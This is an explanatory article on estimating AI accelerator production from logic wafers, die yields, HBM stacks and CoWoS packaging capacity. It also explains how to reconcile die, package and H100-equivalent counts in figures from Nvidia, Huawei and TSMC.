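# Estimating AI chip production from wafers, yields, memory and packaging capacity

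## How an AI accelerator is made and why its output must be estimated

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market, and AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design accelerators. None of them publishes how many it builds, so analysts estimate the number from three inputs that every accelerator requires: processed silicon wafers, a special kind of memory, and time on the packaging lines that join the two. Few companies supply any of these inputs, and all three have been scarce since 2023, so analysts can infer a good deal about accelerator production from estimates of their supply.

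Governments have reasons to want estimates of chip production. For example, US rules for licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China require applicants to show that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity left for US customers. *AI chip components documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists testing this condition as one use of its data. Production estimates can also be used in a chip balance, an account in which the chips a country has produced and imported must equal the chips it holds plus those it has exported, lost or retired. The production figure must come from a source other than declared holdings, because an account built only from declarations would still balance if a chip were left out of all of them.

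### From blank wafer to tested package

The word "chip" can mean either a bare die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the whole packaged device. One package may contain several dies, so confusing the two meanings can double a count. "Accelerator" is safer if it always means one finished package, containing compute dies and any memory attached to them.

Nvidia builds every product in its Blackwell generation, including the B200 and its successor, the B300, from a pair of compute dies. Each die is at the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is about 850 square millimetres. To put more silicon than that in one processor, a designer has to join separate dies. Nvidia connects its two with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one.

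Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank silicon disc 300 millimetres across enters a production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC builds transistors and wiring on the disc layer by layer. The finished wafer leaves the line weeks or months later with dozens of compute dies on it. Blackwell uses a TSMC process called 4NP, which belongs to the 5-nanometre family despite the 4 in its name.

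The next steps are wafer test, in which probes check each die, and dicing, in which a saw separates the dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's estimates of the inputs that accelerators consume, allows one to four weeks for these steps. The share of dies that pass is the die yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get larger because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect.

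The memory comes from other factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. According to Nvidia's technical description, the B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies each, for a total of 288 gigabytes; the B200 has 192 gigabytes. A B300 therefore needs 96 memory dies for its two compute dies, not counting the base die under each stack.

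Manufacturers combine compute dies and HBM using a process that TSMC calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. They first place the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, while it is still part of a wafer with many others. They then cut the wafer up and mount each piece on a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. HBM gets its speed from thousands of short parallel wires, which conventional packaging cannot fit closely enough together. Limited CoWoS capacity can therefore delay accelerators even when their chips are finished.

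A final test follows. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage is expensive because good compute dies and memory are scrapped along with the bad package. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the products that customers receive, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*.

At any moment, many dies and packages are still in production. This work in progress has used some inputs but not yet others. For example, a compute die waiting for packaging has used its share of a logic wafer but no HBM.

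### What the companies publish

Nvidia reports revenue rather than chip counts. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, splits this figure only by type of customer, with $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers (operators of the largest data centres) and $47.5 billion from the rest. This split does not separate the B300 from the B200 or the newer Rubin generation, and the segment also includes network switches and central processors, which Nvidia's August 2026 results list among its Data Center products.

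To convert sales into a number of accelerators, an analyst must assume a product mix and a price for each product, and the result depends heavily on the price. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough figure for a B300 in its study of Huawei, $1 billion of sales means 25,000 accelerators. At $30,000 each, it means about 33,000. Nvidia's balance sheet is not much more useful, because it reports inventories as a single company-wide figure, valued at production cost, which was $31.6 billion at the end of July 2026.

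TSMC's reports are more useful for logic. The company divides its wafer revenue by process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre node brought in 33 percent of that revenue and the 5-nanometre node 28 percent (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). The 28 percent combines Blackwell dies with chips for other customers and other uses. Epoch AI converts such revenue into wafers by dividing it by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, it divides $10.08 billion of 5-nanometre revenue by $17,500 to get 576,000 wafers. Its price range of $16,000 to $19,000 would give about 530,000 to 630,000 wafers.

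TSMC discloses neither its CoWoS capacity nor a separate packaging revenue figure from which to estimate it. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, described that capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Six days earlier, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gave a figure of at least 200,000 wafers a month and attributed it to "market chatter". Much of the public record on packaging consists of such general descriptions and unconfirmed figures. Epoch AI relies on year-end figures from industry analysts and interpolates linearly between them.

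Memory makers sell HBM alongside ordinary memory and rarely report its sales separately, but they occasionally disclose what percentage of revenue it makes up. SK Hynix said HBM accounted for 40 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory, in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole HBM market by multiplying SK Hynix's DRAM revenue by that percentage, then dividing by an outside firm's estimate of the company's share of the HBM market. The result is in dollars, so converting it to gigabytes of memory requires a price per gigabyte.

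### The smallest ceiling

Each input can support only so many accelerators. Suppose that in some period there are D working compute dies, M stacks of HBM and enough packaging capacity for P packages, and that a share y of packages survive to the end. A B300 needs two compute dies and eight stacks, so the number N of finished B300s obeys

N ≤ y × min(D/2, M/8, P)

where "min" picks the smallest of the three quantities. Some invented numbers show how it works. With 100,000 dies there is logic for 50,000 accelerators. With 360,000 stacks there is memory for 45,000, and the packaging line has room for 48,000. Memory runs out first, so it is the binding input, and if 95 percent of packages survive, output cannot exceed 42,750. About 10,000 compute dies are left over. Nvidia could keep them as a die bank, a stock of finished dies for later packaging, but doubling the supply of logic wafers would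 not yield one more accelerator in that period.

The input that limits AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together consumed 98 percent of the world's CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. After TSMC expanded capacity, their share fell to 84 percent by the fourth quarter of 2025, while their share of HBM rose to 97 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that packaging was the bottleneck first and memory afterwards. This is plausible, but the consumption and supply figures are both estimates, and small errors matter most when the share is close to 100 percent.

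The same four designers, however, used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment also run on leading-edge chips. A ceiling computed from all of that capacity would be valid, but at about ten times what the four designers used, it would be too loose to be much use. To tighten it, an analyst needs to know how many wafers TSMC allots to Nvidia, which is confidential.

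### Bounds and best estimates

An upper bound is a number that output cannot exceed if the premises behind it hold. Every assumption used to calculate it must therefore favour higher output. This means using the highest plausible yields and the lowest plausible inputs per accelerator, and counting stocks left over from earlier periods as supply.

An upper bound on production has to include every source of each input, and this is the condition analysts most easily break. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM. The others will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, or a slower kind of memory that isn't HBM. An analyst who counted only domestic HBM would calculate a maximum of about 240,000 accelerators for Huawei, less than a sixth of the median estimate. Even if the arithmetic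 were correct, that figure would be a maximum only for accelerators that use Chinese-made HBM.

A lower bound is a number that output must at least have reached, and it calls for different evidence, such as sales. Capacity guarantees no output, even if the calculation assumes poor yields, because factories can stand idle and TSMC can give a line to another customer. Dividing a company's revenue from accelerators alone by the highest plausible price gives the minimum number of accelerators it sold, which must have been built at some point.

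A best estimate, unlike a bound, uses the most likely value for each assumption, and it normally comes with a range. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 10,000 simulated draws, each with a different combination of yields, prices and other uncertain values. One draw in twenty therefore lies above the top of the range. This means the top of a 90 percent interval is not an upper bound and can't support a claim that a country *cannot* have built more than some number of chips.

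### Forward from capacity, backward from revenue

Analysts can run the calculation in either direction. Working forward, they estimate how many accelerators a given manufacturing capacity could have produced. Epoch AI uses this method to project how many accelerators Huawei could build with only Chinese-made HBM. It starts with another firm's estimates of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, devotes to HBM, and adds a smaller amount for a second Chinese supplier. It then adjusts for yields and Huawei's share of the output, assumes five months from wafer start to finished accelerator, and divides the resulting HBM supply by the memory in each accelerator. The method is useful for companies that disclose little, and it can be used to forecast production. However, the capacity figures may be rumour, and the method assumes that the production lines were making the product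 being estimated.

Analysts who work backward start from a company's revenue, estimate how many accelerators it sold, and then calculate how many logic wafers and how much HBM and packaging those accelerators required. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia. It dates the logic wafers about ten weeks before each sale, and the HBM and packaging about eight weeks before, to assign each input to the quarter when it was supplied.

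Revenue, however, doesn't capture accelerators that a company built but did not sell. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had made for that market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Of that charge, $1.9 billion was an inventory write-down, which Epoch AI divides by the cost of making an H20 to estimate that it covered 600,000 to 700,000 accelerators. Reuters separately reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in stock at the end of that year. Together these equal roughly 30 percent of the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold in 2025. Epoch AI has to add them separately because they also used wafers, memory and packaging.

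Analysts can also check the two directions against each other, since no group of companies can use more of an input than exists. In a meaningful share of the simulated draws from Epoch AI's model for the first quarter of 2025, the four American designers used more CoWoS capacity than the median estimate of world supply. Those draws must contain an error, but an analyst cannot identify it from the comparison alone. It could be in the number of accelerators, the number of packages per wafer, the timing, or the capacity figure.

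## Choosing what to count: dies, packages, boards or computing power

The same production run gives very different totals depending on the unit counted. According to the narration of a video that Nvidia showed in October 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, the packaging line attaches 32 compute dies and 128 HBM stacks to a single interposer wafer of Blackwell Ultra (B300) accelerators. Each accelerator uses two dies and eight stacks, so the wafer yields 16 accelerators if they all survive. Nvidia mounts most of its B300s in pairs, with one of its own central processors, on a board called a superchip, so the wafer fills eight boards. Its computing power equals that of about 40 H100s, the flagship of the earlier Hopper generation. The wafer's output is therefore 8 boards, 16 accelerators, 32 dies or about 40 H100 equivalents, and a count of "GPUs" (graphics processing units, Nvidia's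 name for its accelerators) is ambiguous.

### Dies and memory stacks per accelerator

These are the contents of one finished package:

| Accelerator | Compute dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 5 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 | 4 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 96 GB version | 2 | 4 |
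| AMD MI300X | 8 | 8 |

The table leaves out dies that only move data in and out of the package, of which Rubin has two. It lists eight memory stacks for the 910C, assuming that the chip's 128 gigabytes come from 16-gigabyte stacks, the size Huawei stockpiled.

Dies are the right unit for working out how many logic wafers a product needs, but a poor one for comparing products, because their sizes vary between designs. The MI300X has eight small compute dies, while the H100 has one large one. Epoch AI puts each die in Huawei's 910C at about 665 square millimetres and each die in its successor, the 950, at about 400. Huawei could therefore double its die count by switching from the 910C to the 950 while using only about a fifth more silicon.

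Board counts can also be ambiguous, because sources differ on what they call a GPU. TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm, reported that the Rubin superchip board carries one central processor and two Rubin GPUs. At the same event, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described a tray with two central processors and "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs". The tray's hardware matches two of the boards, but TrendForce counts each package as a GPU, while Huang counts each die.

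### The rack that changed its name

In March 2025 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL144, a rack of Rubin accelerators named for its 144 dies. The rack holds 72 packages, the same number as the previous Blackwell rack, which Nvidia had named NVL72. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the switch to counting dies the latest rule of "Jensen math" and expected it to need constant explaining.

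Nvidia dropped the rule within a year. In January 2026 it renamed the rack NVL72, and Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, told journalists that Nvidia was "just being consistent" with how it had talked about Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A plan for 1,000 racks would have meant 144,000 GPUs in 2025 and 72,000 in 2026, although the factories would have had to build the same hardware.

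The next generation is even more confusing. Nvidia's keynote slides of March 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) listed a Rubin Ultra rack called NVL576, with 576 GPUs and 2,304 memory stacks. At 16 stacks per package, that is enough memory for 144 packages, so the 576 GPUs must be dies. A year later, in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of its March keynote, Huang described the Rubin Ultra rack as connecting 144 GPUs. However, Epoch AI also lists an NVL576 for Rubin Ultra, but as a system of several racks with 576 chips, and by chips it appears to mean packages. If so, the name NVL576 has been used for two systems, one four times the size of the other.

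### Huang's shipment figures

Nvidia's most useful disclosure about its output has the same problem. On October 28, 2025, Huang told an audience in Washington that the company had shipped six million "Blackwells" in about three and a half quarters of production. He expected the total for Blackwell and the first Rubins to reach 20 million by the end of 2026, compared with four million Hopper GPUs over that generation's whole life. All the figures exclude China.

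There is strong evidence that Huang's "six million of the Blackwells" counted dies, which would mean three million packages. He said that each Blackwell has two GPUs "in one large package", and Nvidia had counted this way before. One of its March slides put "3.6M Blackwell GPUs So Far" beside 1.3 million Hoppers for the four largest US cloud companies, with a note that there were two GPUs per chip. Epoch AI also interprets the six million as dies in its notes on chip sales, and its separate revenue-based estimate of about 2.5 million accelerators is far closer to three million than to six. However, in the same speech Huang described a Blackwell rack as having 72 GPUs, which are packages.

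Hopper has one die per package, so its figure needs no conversion. The others halve:

| Huang's figure, excluding China | As stated | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, lifetime | 4 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell, shipped by late October 2025 | 6 million | 3 million |
| Blackwell and early Rubin, through 2026 | 20 million | 10 million |

The growth from Hopper falls from fivefold to two and a half times. The increase on the slide about cloud companies shrinks even more, from a near tripling (3.6 million against 1.3 million) to a rise of about 40 percent (1.8 million accelerators against 1.3 million).

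Halving the number of dies gives the number of packages only if every package held two dies. Patel and colleagues described plans for a single-die B300 variant. If Nvidia shipped any, the true number of packages would be above three million.

Press reports often omit the explanation. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gave the six million and 20 million figures as GPUs, without mentioning dies. Multiplying CRN's six million by eight HBM stacks gives 48 million stacks for Blackwell, twice the correct total of 24 million.

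### Huawei's 1.6 million dies

In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the Ascend line as a whole. At two dies each, the 910Cs account for only 1.2 million. The rest belong to a successor with four dies, of which Huawei wanted 100,000:

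600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1,600,000

The plan was therefore for 700,000 accelerators, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units for the same year. Dividing all the dies by two would give 800,000. Counting each die as a chip would give 1.6 million, which would appear to confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

The four dies may not all be compute dies. Bloomberg linked the new product loosely to the 950DT, and Epoch AI describes the 950 as having two compute dies, flanked in a purported photograph by what look like input-output dies. If Bloomberg's sources counted the input-output dies too, the plan contained 1.4 million compute dies. The sources also said that their totals included dies already in inventory and reflected Huawei's own assumptions about yield, so the 1.6 million figure does not represent one year's production.

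### What "GPU shipments" includes

Two totals in the same unit can differ because they cover different products. Epoch AI's sales data covers the flagship data-centre accelerators of six designers, including the custom chips that Google and Amazon develop for their own data centres. Epoch excludes gaming cards and counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre card, as zero because so little information about them exists. It lists export versions for China, such as the H20, separately from the full-strength products.

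Including those export versions can raise the number of accelerators much more than it raises total computing power. Analysts put H20 sales at about one million in 2024. Adding them to Huang's figure of four million Hoppers, which excludes China, raises the number of accelerators by a quarter. But an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's rated computing power, so total computing power rises by less than 4 percent.

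Counts of custom chips show wider gaps. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI estimates about 300,000 for that year when counting only Trainium2, the newest model. Older models make up the difference, and Epoch AI estimates their number at between 200,000 and a million. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, sold about 39,000 chips of all kinds in 2024, but Epoch AI infers that some 14,000 were small devices used outside data centres and priced at about a hundredth as much as its accelerators.

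The US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei in 2025 was 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI's is 800,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, in which case both figures could be correct.

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia includes chips without HBM for Huawei but not for Nvidia. Half of the 1.5 million Ascends in its 2026 estimate are 950PRs, which probably lack HBM. Epoch AI says the 950PR is more like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory, than the B300. But it estimates Nvidia's production from the company's share of the world's HBM, which leaves out the RTX Pro 6000. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia if all the units in the estimate are counted, and about an eighth as many if only accelerators with HBM are counted.

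### H100-equivalents

Because an Ascend and a Rubin are such different products, analysts often convert accelerators into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. For a mixture of models, the formula is

H100-equivalents = Σ nᵢ × Rᵢ / 1,979

where nᵢ is the number of accelerators of model i and Rᵢ is that model's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The H100's rate is 1,979. Epoch AI uses rates for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Nvidia's slides rate a rack of 72 B300s at 360,000 on this measure, or 5,000 each, which makes one B300 worth about 2.5 H100s. The same calculation gives a Rubin about 8.4.

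For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators will equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 1.5 million will equal 880,000, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. The Huawei figure is easy to reproduce. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead, which gives about 0.79 of an H100. The 950 comes to about 0.505. With 430,000 of the former and 1.07 million of the latter,

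430,000 × 0.79 + 1,070,000 × 0.505 ≈ 880,000

Nvidia's accelerators average the computing power of 3.9 H100s each. A mix of B300s and Rubins has that average if about a quarter are Rubins. If only a tenth were Rubins, the same 5.9 million accelerators would equal about 18 million H100s rather than 23 million. An error in the product mix can therefore shift the total by millions even when the count of accelerators is right.

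The choice of number format matters even more. The B300 and Rubin, which Epoch AI expects to make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about three times their 8-bit rate. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. Rating every chip at its fastest format would raise Nvidia's 2026 output to about 70 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 1.4 million, cutting Huawei's share to about 2 percent. An analyst would still have to choose between two 4-bit rates for Rubin, because Nvidia quotes 50,000 trillion operations per second for running models and 35,000 for training them.

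Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, since their headline rates often assume sparsity. With sparsity, the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Patel and colleagues say that nobody uses it. Sparsity doubles the H100's 16-bit rate from 989 to 1,979, which is also its 8-bit rate without sparsity, so anyone who finds 1,979 in a table has to check which rate it is.

Peak computing power also doesn't include memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, and for some AI work bandwidth is the limit. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, so they have the same H100-equivalent rating, but the 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR's only 1.6. In Epoch AI's scenario where Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead over it in 2026 is nearly 200-fold in computing power and 71-fold in memory bandwidth.

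H100-equivalents also leave out software, whose effect can be just as large. SemiAnalysis ran the same rack of B300s with two different programs for serving AI models and got 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one and 9,228 with the other. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its real disadvantage larger than H100-equivalents show.

### Recording a count

For others to be able to reconcile a count, it should list the number of accelerators separately for each model, alongside the source's original number and wording. It should also include the number of compute dies and HBM stacks in each accelerator, the products and countries left out, and the dates covered. The stage of production is needed too, because totals can differ between stages. In 2025, for example, Cambricon made 127,673 chips but sold 117,436. H100-equivalents should go in an extra column, with the number format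 noted, because nobody can convert them back to packages without the product mix.

The entry for Huang's Blackwell figure would read: "6 million 'Blackwells', interpreted as compute dies; two dies and eight HBM stacks per accelerator; 3 million accelerators, split between B200 and B300 not given; shipped from the start of production to late October 2025; China excluded." If Nvidia turns out to have shipped some single-die packages, readers can use the entry to recalculate the number of accelerators.

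## From logic wafers to working compute dies

The number of working compute dies, D in the earlier formula for the smallest ceiling, is the product of three quantities:

D = W × n × Y

W is the number of finished wafers, n is the number of dies that fit on each wafer, and Y is the die yield. An analyst who knows the die size can calculate n to within a few percent. Y and W are harder to estimate because manufacturers rarely disclose yields and TSMC does not report how many wafers it makes for each product.

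### Dies per wafer

A common approximation for the number of dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is

n ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge, estimated as the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For the H100's 814-square-millimetre die on a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. Edge losses are 27 percent of the first term for the H100 but 11 percent for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor, because smaller dies fit more closely along the wafer's curved edge.

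The outer edge of a wafer is unusable. Epoch AI assumes this edge is 3 millimetres wide, which reduces the usable diameter to 294 millimetres and the count to about 60 dies. The formula also leaves out the gaps between dies for sawing and the die's actual proportions. These errors amount to a few dies per wafer, which is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

### Three models of yield

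A stray particle or a flaw in a single layer can ruin a die. Yield models start from λ, the average number of such defects per die, equal to die area times defect density. At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die has a λ of 0.814. The models differ in how they assume the defects are spread.

The Poisson model assumes that defects land independently and are equally likely everywhere. The share of dies with no defect is then e^−λ, or 44 percent, which is about 28 of the 63 dies.

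In real factories, defects are spread less evenly. Murphy's model lets the defect density vary between wafers and between parts of a wafer. It assumes a triangular distribution, in which the average density is the most common and the extremes are zero and twice the average. The yield becomes ((1 − e^−λ)/λ)², or 47 percent, which gives 29 or 30 working dies per wafer.

The negative binomial model assumes that defects cluster. It describes the variation in defect density with a gamma distribution, whose long tail represents areas with many defects. The predicted yield is (1 + λ/α)^−α, where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 3, the yield is 49 percent, or about 31 working dies. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model.

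Clustering raises yield because a die can fail only once. If three defects fall on the same die, two others that might have failed are spared. This matters little when defects are rare, but the models diverge as dies get larger or processes get dirtier:

| Die area (mm²) | Defects per cm² | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.1 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 67% | 68% | 69% |
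| 814 | 0.1 | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| 814 | 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| 814 | 0.3 | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 814 | 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 8% |

In the last row, the negative binomial model gives more than four times as many fault-free dies as the Poisson model.

Analysts also use these models to estimate one product's yield from another's. Epoch AI starts with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a die of 137 square millimetres, and assumes, without a measurement, that 70 percent of the dies work. Under the Poisson model, that implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and an 800-square-millimetre die made at the same defect density would yield about 12 percent. Starting from the same 70 percent, Murphy's model gives 17 percent for the large die and the negative binomial model gives 19 percent. Switching from the Poisson model to the negative binomial therefore raises the expected number of working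 large dies by about half.

Under the Poisson model, one wafer would hold about 320 working Kirin dies or 8 working large dies. Epoch AI puts the ratio at 30 to 1, but including edge losses raises it to about 40 to 1.

Designers can respond by making their dies smaller. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason Huawei moved from 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C to 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent. A wafer also fits 143 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger ones. Together, these changes would raise output per wafer from about 7 accelerators' worth of dies to about 25.

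### Selling defective dies

Many dies with a defect still end up in products through die harvesting, in which the chipmaker disables the defective parts and uses the rest. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 identical compute units, called streaming multiprocessors, but the SXM version for large AI servers needs only 132, so a die can still be used with up to 12 defective units.

At wafer test, probes send test patterns through each unit to find the ones that fail. If 12 or fewer fail and the rest of the die works, the manufacturer permanently disconnects the faulty units, typically by blowing microscopic fuses. It then disconnects working units until 132 remain, so that flawless and repaired dies become the same product. A die with more failures may still suit a lower-grade product, such as the PCIe version of the H100, which needs 114 units. The manufacturer scraps dies with a fault in circuitry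 that has no spare.

To estimate the gain, let f be the share of the die's area where a defect disables only a compute unit. Only defects in the remaining area then kill the die, so the Poisson model gives a usable yield of

e^−(1−f)λ

If f is one half and there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield rises from 44 to 67 percent, and the wafer supplies 42 saleable dies instead of 28. The limit of 12 spare units hardly affects this result. Even if every defect disabled two units, a die would need seven defects among its compute units to exceed the limit, and fewer than one die in a million would have that many.

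Harvesting helps most when defects are common. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, it raises the yield in the same calculation from 9 to 30 percent, more than tripling the number of usable dies.

The value of f is a guess, and the real gain could be larger or smaller. The H100 also uses only five of its die's six memory interfaces, so some defects outside the compute units do no harm either. With f at 0.8, the wafer would supply 53 or 54 saleable dies. But a short circuit inside a compute unit can disable the whole die, and some defect-free dies run too slowly or draw too much power to sell. An analyst who needs a strict upper bound can set the yield to 100 percent and count all 63 dies.

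### What a reported yield means

For the same H100 wafer, "yield" could mean 44 percent (fault-free dies), 67 percent (dies good enough for the SXM version) or a higher figure (dies that can go into any product). It might also count packages that fail after assembly as losses, which would lower it. News reports seldom specify which definition they use.

Tom's Hardware questioned a reported yield of 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910B, made by SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. The site was unsure whether the original reporter had understood the figure's context. It also doubted that the total yield was so low, because production would then make no financial sense. That argument is weaker for Huawei than for most companies, because US export controls limit its alternatives. The figure is also hard to interpret without a die size,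 since a 20 percent yield implies 0.35 defects per square centimetre for a die of 456 square millimetres, the size of the original Ascend 910's main die, but 0.24 for a die of 665 square millimetres.

Cambricon's reported yield is similar. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg for a yield of roughly 20 percent on the company's largest dies, which SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre N+2 process. The article does not explain how the figure was obtained. It counts a die as a failure if it has a defect or misses its frequency or voltage targets, but says some failures could go into lesser products. If Cambricon sells them, more than 20 percent of these dies are usable.

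The same article contrasts Cambricon's 20 percent with yields above 60 percent in test runs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Without die sizes, the comparison is weak evidence about the two factories. Under the Poisson model, a process that yields 20 percent on an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 76 percent on a die the size of the Kirin 9020.

Other figures for SMIC have even weaker sources. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* reports a claim from one social-media account. Another account, citing an undisclosed source in China, said the claim was invented. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* says the bank blamed poor yields at SMIC when it cut its forecast for Chinese AI chip revenue by half. The cut shows how seriously the bank takes the problem, but a revenue forecast doesn't measure yield.

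TSMC's yields are probably much better, but the public evidence for them is also indirect. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes "excellent progress in both yield and performance improvement" for its 2-nanometre process but gives no number in that passage. Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes comes from chip specifications, analysts' reports and the press, not from TSMC or its customers.

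Cost models may not be independent evidence of yield. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by engineers at SK Hynix, prices a 3-nanometre wafer at $20,000 and a die of 194.56 square millimetres at $82.13. If the die price covers only the silicon, about 244 of the roughly 315 dies that fit on a wafer must be good, a yield of roughly 77 percent. However, the study takes its yield assumptions from an earlier published cost model, so this figure adds no new evidence about yields at TSMC's factories.

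### Wafers from TSMC's revenue

Analysts can estimate W for each node by the revenue method introduced earlier:

W = wafer revenue × node's share of it / price per wafer

Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue, which also includes services such as packaging and mask-making. TSMC (2025) reported $33.10 billion of total revenue for the third quarter of 2025 and said that the 3-nanometre node accounted for 23 percent of wafer revenue. Epoch AI puts 3-nanometre revenue that quarter at $6.64 billion, which implies wafer revenue of about $29 billion. Applying the 23 percent to total revenue instead would give $7.6 billion and overstate the number of wafers by 15 percent. Rounding adds a smaller error because TSMC gives the shares in whole percentages. The 23 percent could be off by half a point, which would change the wafer estimate by about 2 percent.

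Epoch AI's median prices are $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometre one. They produce these estimates for 2025, shown beside SemiAnalysis's separate estimates for the 3-nanometre node:

| Quarter of 2025 | 5 nm revenue | 5 nm wafers | 3 nm revenue | 3 nm wafers | 3 nm wafers, SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $7.74bn | 442,000 | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 |
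| Second | $9.33bn | 533,000 | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 |
| Third | $10.81bn | 617,000 | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 |
| Fourth | $10.08bn | 576,000 | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 |

Epoch AI's 3-nanometre wafer counts are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI suggests that the difference may come from its use of a fixed wafer price, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and process variants. For SemiAnalysis's counts to match the revenue, the average price per wafer would have to be about $22,700 in the first quarter and $20,800 in the fourth. The first-quarter price is above $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range. Either that range is too low or SemiAnalysis has undercounted, and we can't tell which from the revenue data.

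Wafer prices differ even between customers on the same process. One reason is that dies that fit poorly into the lithography machine's 26-by-33-millimetre field require more exposures per wafer. Yoon and colleagues account for this by adding 2.9 percent to the wafer price for every 10 percent more exposures. Their base price of $20,000 matches Epoch AI's, but it is a market estimate, not based on SK Hynix's own purchases.

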